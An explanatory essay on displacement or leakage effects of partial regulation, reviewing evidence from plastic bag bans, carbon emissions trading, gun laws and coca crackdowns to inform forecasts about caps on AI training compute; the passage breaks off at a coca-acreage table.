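# Displacement effects of regulating one observable activity, and what they predict for limits on AI training runs

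## What displacement is and how it is measured

Displacement is an increase that a rule causes in activity it does not cover. Climate economists call it leakage, and writers on drug policy call it the balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed on one side swells on another. When a rule covers only some places, firms or products, the fall that officials count in the covered activity can overstate what the rule achieved. Proposals to limit the computation used to train an AI model face the same problem. Such limits have little history, so forecasts of what they would displace have to rely on evidence from older rules on other activities.

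California's plastic bag bans are a small example of displacement with good data. Between 2008 and 2015, a number of Californian cities and counties stopped food stores from handing out thin plastic carryout bags at checkout, but left every other kind of plastic bag legal. Many shoppers had been lining their bins with the free bags, so they bought trash bags instead. The economist Rebecca Taylor estimated in *Bag leakage* (2019) that the bans eliminated 40 million pounds of carryout bags, but raised sales of small trash bags by 120% and added 12 million pounds of trash bags overall, offsetting 30% of the reduction.

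### The activity and the outcome

A rule has to restrict something an inspector can count, called the regulated activity. This is often different from the target outcome, which is what the rule is meant to reduce. Bag bans, for example, restrict which bags a cashier can hand out, but their supporters mostly care about litter and its effect on sea life.

Plastic use and litter need not change together, as Papp and Oremus (2025) point out in *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*. Shoppers who switch to thicker bags may use as much plastic as before but litter less, since a heavy bag is less likely to blow away. A ban could also cut plastic use without reducing beach litter, if it exempts the bags that end up on beaches. Papp and Oremus therefore measured litter directly. They matched 182 American bag policies with volunteers' records from 45,067 shoreline cleanups,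 and found that the policies cut plastic bags' share of the collected items by 25 to 47% relative to places without a policy. This does not contradict Taylor's 30%, which concerns plastic use. Extra trash bags offset some of the reduction in plastic production, but probably very little of the reduction in beach litter, because a trash bag full of kitchen waste mostly goes to a landfill.

A limit on AI training has the same two layers. The regulated activity is training compute, and the target outcome is dangerous capability. A training run is the computation that uses data to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), a unit that cannot measure dangerous capability. Compute totals are so large that people compare them by order of magnitude, or factor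 of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^25. Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model later uses to produce answers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or a prohibition. A training-run cap is a threshold above which training is prohibited.

### Five directions of escape

Economists call each way that people can respond to a rule a margin. Five margins cover nearly everything in the literature on displacement.

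The most familiar is place. American states have different gun laws and open borders, and guns travel. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy (2025), in *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States*, cite a study in which, for the average state, 33% of traced crime guns between 2010 and 2019 had come from another state. (That is not a displacement rate. Some of those guns would have crossed the border whatever the law said.)

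Activity can also pass to another actor without changing location. Emissions trading systems, in which a government caps total emissions and firms trade permits, often apply only to firms above some threshold. Two of the studies reviewed in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) find that such thresholds shift resources toward unregulated firms in the same sector, and that those firms pollute more.

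The trash bags are an example of a change of product or method. Another followed Mexico's tax on sugary drinks, after which people consumed less sugar but more fat, sodium and cholesterol, and their total calories did not change. *Bag "Leakage"* (Taylor, 2017), an earlier draft of the bag study, cites this finding from other researchers.

When a rule applies only above or below a certain size, activity can shift to sizes it doesn't cover. Washington State's 2021 bag ban exempts plastic bags above a set thickness, and there is evidence that some shoppers under bans of this kind throw the thick bags away after one use. More often, rules exempt what is below the threshold. If a duty begins at 50 employees, a firm that would have employed 52 people may stop at 49. When many firms do this, the data show bunching, an excess of cases just under the limit.

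Last, people can shift an activity in time, as when car thieves wait for a patrol to end or importers fill their warehouses the month before a tariff takes effect.

Criminologists classify displacement slightly differently. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) lists time and place, and splits product or method into changes of target, tactic and offense. He deliberately leaves out the actor. If a new dealer takes over the corner of one who went to prison, Guerette calls that replacement, because he defines displacement as something a particular offender does. This distinction makes sense in a study of offenders, but it doesn't help someone counting drug sales or tonnes of carbon, who has to include every unit regardless of who produced it.

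Most studies measure displacement on only one or two margins, so their estimates will usually be too low if people are also moving along the others.

### The displacement rate and the net effect on harm

The displacement rate, L, is the increase in the activity outside the rule's scope divided by the reduction inside it. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, defines carbon leakage by the same ratio. In an example from Guerette's guide, a police project prevents 100 crimes in the target area, but 50 more occur in the area next to it. The net reduction is 50 crimes, and L is 50%.

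That calculation treats every crime as equally bad. To drop the assumption, let R be the reduction inside the rule and k the harm done by one displaced unit relative to one removed unit. The rule removes R units and causes LR new ones, each k times as harmful, so the net reduction in harm is

R − LRk = R(1 − Lk)

measured in units of the harm that one removed unit used to do. With R at 100 the formula gives results like these:

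| L | k | Change outside the rule | Net reduction in harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1 | +30 | 70 |
| 120% | 1 | +120 | −20 |
| 120% | 0.5 | +120 | 40 |
| −20% | 1 | −20 | 120 |
| 30% | 4 | +30 | −20 |

When L is above 100%, there is more of the activity in total than before the rule. The rule has failed if the displaced units are as harmful as the old ones, but if they are half as harmful, it can still reduce total harm. Guerette calls this less harmful displacement benign, and gives the example of a street drug market that moves from a residential area to a remote one.

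If L is below zero, the activity also declined where the rule doesn't apply. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits; a more general name is spillover benefit. For example, burglars who don't know exactly where the extra patrols end may avoid the neighboring streets as well.

When k is above 1, even a modest displacement rate can cancel a rule's benefit. Taylor's draft cites research which found that bans on smoking in public places moved smokers into private places, where they exposed non-smokers, especially young children, to smoke. This harm matters even if few cigarettes move. A rule does net damage when k exceeds 1/L, where L is the displacement rate. At a displacement rate of 30%, the displaced unit must be more than 3.3 times as harmful as the original, and at 67%, more than about 1.5 times.

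Some published leakage rates combine L and k. Ritz measures leakage in tonnes of emissions, so the rate already reflects any difference in emissions per unit of output between unregulated and regulated firms. When regulated firms respond only by producing less, the rate equals Lk, where L is the share of lost output that moves to unregulated firms and k is those firms' emissions per unit of output relative to regulated firms'. Multiplying this rate by k again would count the difference in emissions twice.

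The third part of Ritz's breakdown is that regulated firms can also cut emissions by cleaning up their production. The rule then costs them less, so they lose less output to rivals, and their emissions fall more for each unit of output they lose. A rule will therefore displace less if people can comply by improving how they do the activity, not only by doing less of it.

### What a simple market predicts

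For goods traded in a market, supply and demand alone give a rough value of L. Suppose total output is Q, producers outside the rule supply a share s of it, and the rule cuts the output of producers inside it by R units. At the old price, buyers now want R more units than producers are selling, so the price rises by a fraction p.

The higher price closes the gap from both ends. Outside producers expand. Their supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which their output rises when the price rises by 1%, so they add ηp times their output, sQ. Buyers meanwhile cut back. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in purchases for a 1% rise in price, a negative number, so they give up |ε|pQ units. The price stops rising when the two responses add up to the missing quantity:

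R = ηpsQ + |ε|pQ

The first term on the right is the displaced activity. Divide it by R, and p and Q cancel:

L = ηs / (ηs + |ε|)

Displacement is high when outside sellers expand easily and buyers are reluctant to go without. If η = 2, |ε| = 0.5 and half of supply lies outside the rule (s = 0.5), L is 1/1.5, or 67%. If only a tenth lies outside, L is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Wider coverage reduces displacement, but a rule that covers 90% of the market still loses more than a quarter of its effect because the remaining producers respond strongly to price.

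Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derive an equivalent formula for forest reserves. A reserve takes timber off the market, the timber price rises, and landowners elsewhere cut more trees. Their formula uses the ratio of reserved to unreserved supply in place of s, and multiplies the result by k, which here is the carbon released per unit of harvest elsewhere divided by the carbon saved per unit in the reserve. When both elasticities are 1 in absolute value, the two carbon amounts are equal, and the reserve is a tenth as large as the rest of the market, they put leakage at 47%.

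They also point out that, counterintuitively, small restrictions leak proportionally more than large ones. An isolated project is too small to disturb a market in absolute terms, but it leaves nearly the whole market outside the rule and able to replace the lost supply. With η = 2 and |ε| = 0.5, L rises toward 80% as the rule's coverage approaches zero.

The formula rests on assumptions that real cases often break. It assumes that buyers don't care who produced the good. Murray and colleagues stress that leakage depends critically on how easily buyers can replace the restricted timber with other timber, and where they can't, the formula overstates L. It also assumes that everyone faces the same price and that producers are too small to influence it. Ritz drops the assumption that producers are small and models an industry with a limited number of large firms. Under fairly weak conditions,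 rivals then produce more than half of the output that regulated firms give up. The formula also assumes small changes. Economists estimate elasticities from ordinary price movements, and a ban that removes half of supply may push the price far beyond anything in the data. Finally, the formula assumes that regulated producers keep to their lower output however high the price rises.

Under these assumptions, L always lies between 0 and 100%. An estimate outside that range suggests that something other than this price mechanism is involved, or that the estimate is wrong.

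### Three ways to estimate displacement

To measure a rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Difference-in-differences does this by subtracting the change in an unregulated group from the change in the regulated group over the same period. In the bag study by Papp and Oremus, plastic bags' share of shoreline litter rose during those years both in places with policies and in places without, but it rose markedly less where there were policies. A town that only compared its own beach before and after its ban could easily have concluded that the ban increased litter. The 25 to 47% figure is the difference between the two groups' increases, expressed relative to an average share of 4.5%.

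The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but Papp and Oremus checked it indirectly. They found no sign that the groups were already diverging in the years before each policy. They also ran the same analysis on bottles, straws and food containers, which a bag policy should not affect, and found no decline.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold at which a rule changes. If a safety duty begins at 50 employees, firms with 49 and firms with 51 are presumably much alike apart from the duty, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 50 is likely to be its effect. The result holds only for firms near the threshold and is weak evidence about firms with 5,000 employees. The method also fails when firms choose which side to be on, because the firms at 49 are then those keenest to avoid the duty.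 In that case, researchers can instead measure how many firms bunch just below the threshold.

To build a simulation model, the modeler specifies how producers, buyers and trading partners respond to prices, then runs the model with and without the rule and compares the results. The market formula above is a very small model of this type. The large ones are computable general equilibrium models, which track all the markets of an economy together. Chen and colleagues report that 64% of the modeling studies in their review of emissions trading use them. Unlike studies of observed data, a simulation model can hold everything else constant and add up effects across a whole economy. It is also the only one of the three methods available before a rule exists. However, its results depend heavily on its elasticities and other assumptions.

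### When the comparison group moves too

Both methods that use observed data assume that the rule does not affect the comparison group, though researchers often leave this assumption unstated. Displacement affects somebody the rule does not cover, so the assumption may not hold when displacement occurs.

Suppose a rule covers one of two similar areas. Activity in the regulated area falls from 100 to 80. Half of the lost activity moves next door, where activity rises from 100 to 110, and nothing else changes. The displacement rate is 50%, and the true net fall is 10. Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison area's change from the regulated area's, −20 − (+10), and gives a fall of 30. This is three times the true figure because the method adds the displaced units to the rule's effect instead of subtracting them.

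Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, give the general result. When the groups may affect each other, the method identifies the effect on the regulated group minus the effect on the comparison group, but not either effect separately. A reported fall of 30 is consistent with the example above, where the net fall is 10. It is also consistent with a fall of 30 in the regulated area and no change next door (a net fall of 30), or with a fall of 40 in the regulated area and 10 next door (a net fall of 50). The estimate alone cannot be used to distinguish these cases. An estimate of zero is just as ambiguous, since the rule may have had no effect anywhere or the same effect everywhere.

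*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) recounts Sobel's 2006 result that when subjects influence one another, the difference between treated and untreated averages mixes direct effects with spillovers, even in a randomized experiment.

The error is different when displaced activity scatters. If the 10 units spread evenly over ten comparison areas of 100 each, the average comparison area rises by 1, and the method estimates a fall of 21, very close to the true fall of 20 in the regulated area. But the estimate doesn't show that half of this fall was activity moving elsewhere, so a researcher can measure the effect on the regulated group almost exactly and learn nothing about displacement.

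The usual remedy is to find a comparison group that the rule cannot affect and to study the neighbors separately. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, sorts places into rings by distance from the regulated area, such as 0 to 20 miles, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60, estimates the spillover in each ring, and uses only places beyond the last ring for comparison. The choice of comparison group can determine the finding. Butts discusses two studies of Empowerment Zones, poor American neighborhoods where the federal government gave businesses incentives to locate. One compared the zones with areas that had applied and lost, typically far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the zones also helped people just across the boundary.

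Police analysts do something similar with a buffer area around the target and a control area further out. They summarize the result in a weighted displacement quotient, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing writes as

(Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

where D, R and C are crime counts in the buffer, the response area and the control area, and the subscripts a and b mean after and before. Put the earlier example into it, with a distant control that stays at 100: (1.1 − 1.0)/(0.8 − 1.0) = −0.5. The sign is the reverse of L's, so a negative quotient means displacement.

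These methods work only if spillovers are local. Butts notes that the approach fails when a shock is big enough to change prices or wages in distant places. For a good with a single world price, there may be no unaffected place to use as a comparison, so researchers have to measure activity outside the regulated area directly or return to models.

A correct estimate of a policy's effect in one place can also be a poor guide to its effect if adopted everywhere. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy make this point about gun laws. A study of one state's law normally estimates its effect while neighboring states keep their own laws and guns still come in across the border. That estimate is useful to the state but a poor guide to a national law, which would close that route and could have a noticeably larger effect. Policymakers who reject a law because it did little in one state may be rejecting one that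 would work if every state adopted it.

### What studies fail to count

Displaced activity is often harder to observe than the original activity because some people move it to avoid being seen. Coca growing is relatively easy to measure because fields are visible from above. Even so, *Diffusion of crime control benefits* (Dávalos and Morales, 2022) reports that the satellite images used in Colombia's annual coca survey identify fields with 87 to 90% accuracy. The United Nations drugs office then has to check on the ground and correct for cloud and for fields already destroyed. Gun researchers have less complete data, since the federal firearms bureau traces only guns used in crimes and many of those traces fail. If a study measures the whole fall in the activity a rule covers but only part of the rise elsewhere, its estimate of L will be too low.

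Other substitute activity is easy to observe but gets left out because nobody thinks to include it. Taylor's 30% covers only plastic. The 2017 draft also counted paper, and estimated that the Californian policies added 61 million pounds of paper carryout bags a year, more than the weight of all the plastic they removed. Measured by the weight of all bags, displacement was well over 100%. Whether that matters depends on k, and so on the target outcome. Heavier bags take up more landfill space and produce more emissions when they are made, but a paper bag in the sea is presumably less harmful to turtles than a plastic one. Researchers have to list the possible substitutes before they collect data, because they can't find a shift into something they didn't measure.

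Some displacement takes much longer to appear than others. Shoppers adjust almost at once. In Taylor's draft, sales of small trash bags were about 53% higher in the first month of a policy and 68% higher in the second. A firm facing a new carbon price, however, will usually keep running its existing plant and build the next one elsewhere, so a study that ends after two or three years may not detect any displacement. Chen and colleagues note that many large simulation models assume capital cannot move and so leave out the relocation of investment, which is the form of leakage that appears most clearly in observed data across several trading systems.

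The market formula illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose half of supply is outside the rule and |ε| is 0.5. In the first year, outside producers can only run their existing plants a little harder, so η is 0.2 and L is 17%. Once they have had time to build, η rises to 2 and L to 67%. Buyers also find alternatives over the years, which raises |ε| and lowers L, so the long-run figure could be lower. Still, an evaluation that correctly measured 17% at the end of year one would be a poor forecast of year ten.

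## How much activity carbon pricing moves across borders

Carbon prices have been in force long enough for researchers to compare forecasts of displacement with what happened. Most of the evidence comes from emissions trading. A government caps the total emissions of a group of plants and issues one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide under the cap. Each plant must hand in an allowance for every tonne it emits. Plants that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare allowances to plants that can't, and the trading price is the carbon price. Governments auction some allowances and give others away. Chen and colleagues count 38 such systems in 2025, covering about 23% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Much of the research is on the European Union's system, which began in 2005 and covers power stations and heavy industry.

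### How a carbon price can raise emissions elsewhere

The most familiar channel of carbon leakage is competitiveness. A steelmaker that pays for its carbon emissions has higher costs than a foreign rival that doesn't, so it loses sales to that rival. Over time it may also build its next furnace abroad, which economists call investment leakage.

Leakage through fuel prices needs no factory to move. When regulated countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and everyone else burns more. This reverses the market formula for L, the displacement rate, because the rule now removes demand instead of supply. If buyers outside the rule account for a share s of fuel use, the same algebra gives

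L = |ε|s / (|ε|s + η)

where ε is again the elasticity of demand and η the elasticity of supply. With |ε| = 0.5, η = 1 and 80% of fuel use outside the rule, L is 29%. If fuel producers barely respond to price, with η at 0.1, L is 80%, because they go on extracting nearly as much and somebody buys it.

A carbon price can also reduce emissions in unregulated countries, because it encourages firms to develop cleaner methods that firms there may adopt. It also changes what people can afford and what they choose to buy. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which this income channel reduces emissions elsewhere and one in which it raises them.

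Emissions can also move within a country, for example to firms too small for the system to cover or to other sectors. In one model of a scheme for American power plants, electricity became more expensive, so households and firms burned more fuel themselves.

Trading also moves emissions, from plants that sell allowances to plants that buy them. Ciaccio, Moscone and Tosetti (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Firm Performance in Europe*, used data on 7,346 industrial sites from 2001 to 2017 and found that the EU system cut emissions by 26 to 29% at regulated plants that didn't trade allowances. The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for plants that did. They conclude that trading neutralizes the environmental benefit. That seems too strong, because under a binding cap a buyer can emit an extra tonne only if a seller gives one up, so movement between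 the two isn't leakage. An average effect near zero could just as well mean that the cap was loose, and for much of that period there were more allowances than plants needed.

### What the models predict and what researchers have observed

Chen and colleagues found 25 modeling studies whose leakage rates could be compared. The estimates range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%, which Chen and colleagues warn against applying to any particular system. The estimates vary partly because the policies differ. The rate is lower when the system covers more of the world's emissions, and about 9 percentage points lower when the policy includes a measure against leakage, such as a charge on imports. The modelers' choices also affect the results. Models of the whole economy give rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models, which often cover only energy or one carbon-intensive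 industry.

In these models, a higher carbon price is not associated with a higher leakage rate. The rate, L, is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut in emissions at home, so a higher price can push more emissions abroad and leave L unchanged if the cut at home grows in the same proportion.

For studies of observed data, Chen and colleagues pooled the results separately for each kind of movement:

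| Outcome measured | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International trade | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity generation outside US regional systems | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| – coal-fired only | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| – other than coal | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.83 |
| Emissions moved within firms | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the effects on investment and on coal-fired generation are statistically significant, and the coal effect is small. Each row is based on three or four studies.

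None of these numbers is a leakage rate, because L compares the rise in emissions outside the policy with the reduction inside it. The investment figure comes from studies that measure the number or value of investments, not tonnes, so it does not mean that 107% of the emissions cut at home reappeared abroad. Even a percentage rise in outside emissions is not L, since it is measured against what was emitted there before. Suppose a policy cuts 40 million tonnes and emissions at unregulated plants rise by 4%. L is 10% if those plants used to emit 100 million tonnes, and 100% if they used to emit 1,000 million.

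*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, OECD, 2025) estimates actual leakage rates from trade data for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate was about 3%, but the average was 14% because a minority of cases had far higher rates. Rates were much higher in small open economies and in emission-intensive sectors such as basic metals, so the median is a poor guide for a government with a large steel industry.

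### Multinational companies

Companies that already have factories in several countries should find it easiest to move their emissions. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for such moves using data from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that surveys companies on behalf of investors. Their sample covered 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 owned plants in the EU system. They calculated Europe's share of each company's worldwide emissions. If regulated companies were moving production out of Europe, that share should have fallen faster for them than for unregulated ones.

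Regulated companies cut their European emissions by 8.7% relative to unregulated companies. Their emissions elsewhere showed no significant rise, even in the sectors that the European Commission considers most at risk of leakage. The researchers used the share data to rule out leakage above about 14% of the European reductions.

The tonnage figures are less conclusive. In the full sample, regulated companies' emissions fell by 0.515 million tonnes in Europe and rose by 0.107 million tonnes elsewhere, relative to unregulated companies. The rise is 21% of the fall, but the margin of error around the rise runs from below zero to nearly the whole European reduction. The 14% ceiling therefore rests on the share comparison, which is more precise because it cancels out anything that makes a whole company grow or shrink. The ceiling also applies only to movement within companies. If a European cement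 maker lost customers to a Turkish one, this study would not detect it.

Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021) used data from the same survey in *Exporting pollution*, but concluded that multinationals based in countries with strict environmental policies do more of their polluting in countries with weaker ones. They compared the overall strictness of countries' environmental policies, while Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested a single carbon price when that price was low. Both conclusions may be right if a country's rules as a whole cost companies more than that carbon price did.

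Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, looked for leakage to African subsidiaries of multinationals with European operations, where it seemed likely. They located almost 16,000 subsidiaries of more than 1,500 such multinationals, in industries such as manufacturing, mining and oil. Few of these sites publish emissions figures, so the researchers used maps of emissions around each location from 2010 to 2019.

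Känzig and colleagues then needed companies that faced different carbon prices. An EU allowance has the same price everywhere, but in 2019 the trading system covered 50% of emissions in Norway and only 21% in France. About half of the countries also had a carbon tax. Averaged over all emissions, the carbon price that year was about €21 a tonne in France, €11 in Germany and €55 in Sweden. They weighted these national prices by where each company held its European assets in 2007–2009, before the study period, so that later moves could not affect the measure.

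When a company's exposure to carbon pricing rose by one standard deviation, emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by a little over 2%. In a simpler comparison, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries grew about 2.4% more than emissions around German-owned ones after France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not. The effect was larger in African countries with weaker environmental policies. At the country level, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with about 5% more emissions in low-income countries.

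These results may be consistent with the European null result, since a 2% rise at African sites could be too small to notice in a multinational's worldwide total. In *Global Spillovers of Carbon Taxes*, a summary of their study, Känzig, Marenz and Olbert judge the leakage unlikely to undermine Europe's own reductions, partly because African emissions are much lower to start with. But one of their findings points to a larger shift. Companies with more exposure invested less in Europe, but their worldwide investment didn't change significantly, which suggests that the money went elsewhere. Worldwide emissions didn't change significantly either, among the companies for which they had data. If those emissions truly stayed the same, everything cut in Europe reappeared abroad, but an insignificant result for a subset of companies is weak evidence of that.

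### Power plants in the northeastern United States

Electricity generation can move across a border without anyone relocating a factory. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, or RGGI, is a carbon trading system for power plants that ten northeastern states launched in 2009. Their grid connects to states with no carbon price, so a utility can buy power from a plant across the border.

Using detailed data on generation and transmission, Fell and Maniloff (2018) found in *Leakage in regional environmental policy* that RGGI reduced coal-fired generation in the member states and increased generation at efficient combined-cycle gas plants in surrounding regions. Activity leaked to a cleaner source, so k, the harm done by a displaced unit relative to a removed one, was well below 1. A coal plant emits very roughly 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 0.4.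 Even if gas plants across the border replaced every lost megawatt-hour of coal power, emissions from that power would still fall by about 60%. Maniloff and Fell (2015) presented an earlier version as *Beneficial Leakage*.

RGGI's overall benefit is less certain. Gas became cheaper in the same years, and one study in the review by Chen and colleagues attributes more of the shift toward gas to its price than to RGGI. Another evaluation, co-authored by the economist Abdul Munasib, compared the RGGI states with a combination of other states weighted to resemble them. It found that emissions from coal power fell but total emissions from electricity did not, and it found some evidence of leakage to neighboring states.

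Studies of power plants also leave out the fuel market, where coal that American plants don't burn can go to other buyers. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Daubanes and co-authors with a leakage rate of 42%. Daubanes and co-authors add that the switch from coal to gas came with higher American coal exports and more gas production worldwide. They argue that counting these could push total leakage above 100%.

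Forecasts and observations agree best for electricity. In another model, leakage from California's trading system was 45%, and studies of observed data also find movement across state lines. Electricity is identical wherever it is generated, transmission lines already connect the states, and the next state may have no carbon price. These conditions are close to what the simple market formula assumes.

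### Sister firms in China and Japan

China tested emissions trading in several regional pilots before setting up a national market. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Carbon Leakage within Firm Ownership Networks*, combined firms' tax records with ownership data. Regulated firms shifted production to unregulated firms with the same owner, and the unregulated firms' emissions rose by 8.3%. Once the researchers accounted for this shift, the pilots had no statistically significant effect on firms' total emissions.

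The average carbon price in the pilots was only about $5 a tonne, but moving an order from one subsidiary to another costs very little, so a small price difference may be enough to justify it. The leakage occurred mainly where regulators gave firms a fixed quantity of allowances. Such a firm can cut its output and keep all its allowances, whereas a firm that receives allowances in proportion to output loses some when it produces less.

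Investment also moved quickly. Chen and colleagues report that studies covering just three years of the pilots found regulated firms setting up subsidiaries in unregulated parts of China and abroad.

The opposite happened in Japan, where Tokyo and the neighboring prefecture of Saitama run their own emissions trading systems. Sadayuki and Arimura (2021), also in the review, found that companies under these systems cut emissions at their unregulated facilities as well as their regulated ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to energy-efficiency improvements that spread through the company. A manager who finds a way to save energy at a regulated site has a reason to use it at the others, since it lowers their fuel bills too.

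In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' theoretical model, a carbon price can either raise or lower a company's emissions abroad. The company shifts emissions abroad if its sites can easily replace one another. If they can't, the carbon price raises its overall costs and prices, so it sells less everywhere and its emissions abroad fall too. Improvements in technology that spread between sites also lower emissions abroad. This may explain the contrast between the Chinese and Japanese firms, but nobody has compared them directly, and the regulations differ in many other ways.

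### Why the forecasts are higher than the observations

Outside electricity and investment, researchers using real data have mostly found less leakage than the models' average of 27%. One reason is that the early EU system was much milder than the policies in the models. In the trial phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued too many allowances and the price collapsed. The price later fell again, from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and it stayed below €10 from the start of 2012 to the start of 2018.

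Factories in exposed industries also received most of their allowances free. A company that would lose its free allowances by closing a European site has a reason to keep it open. Free allowances also seem to weaken the incentive to cut emissions, although in theory they shouldn't, because using a free allowance means giving up the chance to sell it. *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) cites evidence that firms with few free allowances cut emissions by 7% more between 2017 and 2019 than firms with many.

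Relocation is also expensive. A cement kiln or blast furnace represents decades of investment. Energy is a small part of most manufacturers' total costs. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues discuss a study of German companies, which found that the EU system encouraged investment abroad, but mainly among a small group of firms with relatively little capital tied up in plant. Demand, recessions and electricity prices have probably influenced trade more than a carbon price of a few euros per tonne, and they make a small effect of that price hard to detect.

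The remaining reason is that the studies and the models don't cover the same kinds of leakage. Comparing regulated with unregulated firms leaves out anything that affects both, such as a fall in the world price of coal. The fuel-price channel is therefore almost undetectable in firm-level data, though many of the models include it. Many large models also leave out investment leakage, which some of the studies measure. For these reasons, the low observed figures don't refute the models' 27%, and the investment results don't confirm it.

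### Whether leakage will stay low

The conditions behind the low European figures are ending. The allowance price has occasionally reached €100. According to Germany's Science Media Center (2025), companies receive fewer free allowances each year from 2026 and will have to buy all their allowances by 2034, while the EU phases in a matching charge on the carbon in certain imports.

Evidence from the 2010s suggests that leakage grows as the policy tightens. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, studied the materials that French manufacturers buy, such as steel, glass and chemicals. They compared imports of products that the EU's carbon pricing system regulates with imports of products that it doesn't. For the average manufacturer, the system raised the non-EU share of regulated imports from 29.7% to 34% between 2004 and 2019. Some of the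 increase came from firms buying from a non-European country for the first time.

The effect became statistically significant only in 2013. Coster and colleagues note that an earlier study of trade, which found no leakage, stopped in 2011, before the system put much pressure on firms. Their study also includes companies that no carbon regulator covers. A study of regulated steelmakers' factories would miss a carmaker that switches to imported steel, even though the switch moves emissions abroad.

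The increase of 4.3 percentage points is a change in where imports come from, and converting it into a leakage rate would require knowing how much carbon each supplier emits. Coster and colleagues also modelled the same firms using data from before the system began. In their model, a carbon tax of €100 a tonne shifted imports about as much as they had observed, although the actual price in 2019 was under €25. Firms may have been preparing for the higher prices they expected later, in which case the current price is a poor guide to how much they will shift their imports.

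The evidence on investment is similar. In *Environmental policy and investment location*, D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025) modeled where firms place new capacity and found that those with energy-intensive technology, or no easy way to switch fuels, are more likely to invest outside the EU system. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, describe the overall effect as small.

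The most recent results on the EU system are more encouraging. Bogachev and Venmans compared regulated plants with unregulated ones of similar size in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. They estimate that the system cut emissions by about 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020 and 41% in 2021–2023. They also cite French research in which unregulated competitors' emissions fell by less than 1%, so they do not seem to have taken over the lost production.

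We can infer little from that about leakage abroad. If a plant produced less because its customers had switched to imports, the fall would still count as a success. Bogachev and Venmans also exclude companies that own both regulated and unregulated plants, which is sensible for measuring the effect on regulated plants but removes the kind of company that shifted production in China. When reductions grow this much, even a constant leakage rate means more leakage. If L were 10% throughout, displaced emissions would be 1.2% of the regulated plants' baseline in the 2008–2012 phase and 4.1% in 2021–2023.

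L may not stay constant as the carbon price rises. In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' theoretical model, a low price causes a little leakage, a higher one makes it worthwhile to invest in cleaner technology that then spreads abroad, and a very high one drives out so much production that the investment no longer pays. They found no conclusive relationship between price and leakage in their data, but the price in their sample never went above €24.

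Forecasters should therefore expect more leakage from heavy industry as companies start to pay in full, since the finding of little leakage so far comes from a period when allowances were cheap and mostly free. Even afterward, researchers will struggle to measure how much more, because the import charge arrives just as the free allowances disappear and the two effects will be hard to separate. Exports may give the clearest signal. Bogachev and Venmans point out that the EU exports about a fifth of the steel it makes, and the import charge does nothing for a European mill competing abroad against rivals that pay no carbon price.

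## Where coca growing and drug traffic go after a crackdown

Coca is a shrub whose leaves are the raw material for cocaine, and nearly all of it grows in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia. In 1990, Peru and Bolivia had about four fifths of the planted area. Ten years later, Colombia had almost three quarters of it, and the total had barely changed. This shift is the standard example of the balloon effect. *Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)* (Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España) quotes the drug policy researcher Peter Reuter's version of the hypothesis, in which tougher enforcement in one place moves the activity to another with only temporary inconvenience to those involved, and users eventually notice little change in price or availability. Under this hypothesis, L, the displacement rate, is close to 100%.

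The UN figures for planted area, in thousands of hectares, show the shift and what followed it:

| Year | Colombia | Peru and Bolivia | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 40 | 172 | 212 |
| 2000 | 163 | 58 | 221 |
| 2010 | 62 | 92 | 154 |
| 2024 | 261 | 124 | 385 |

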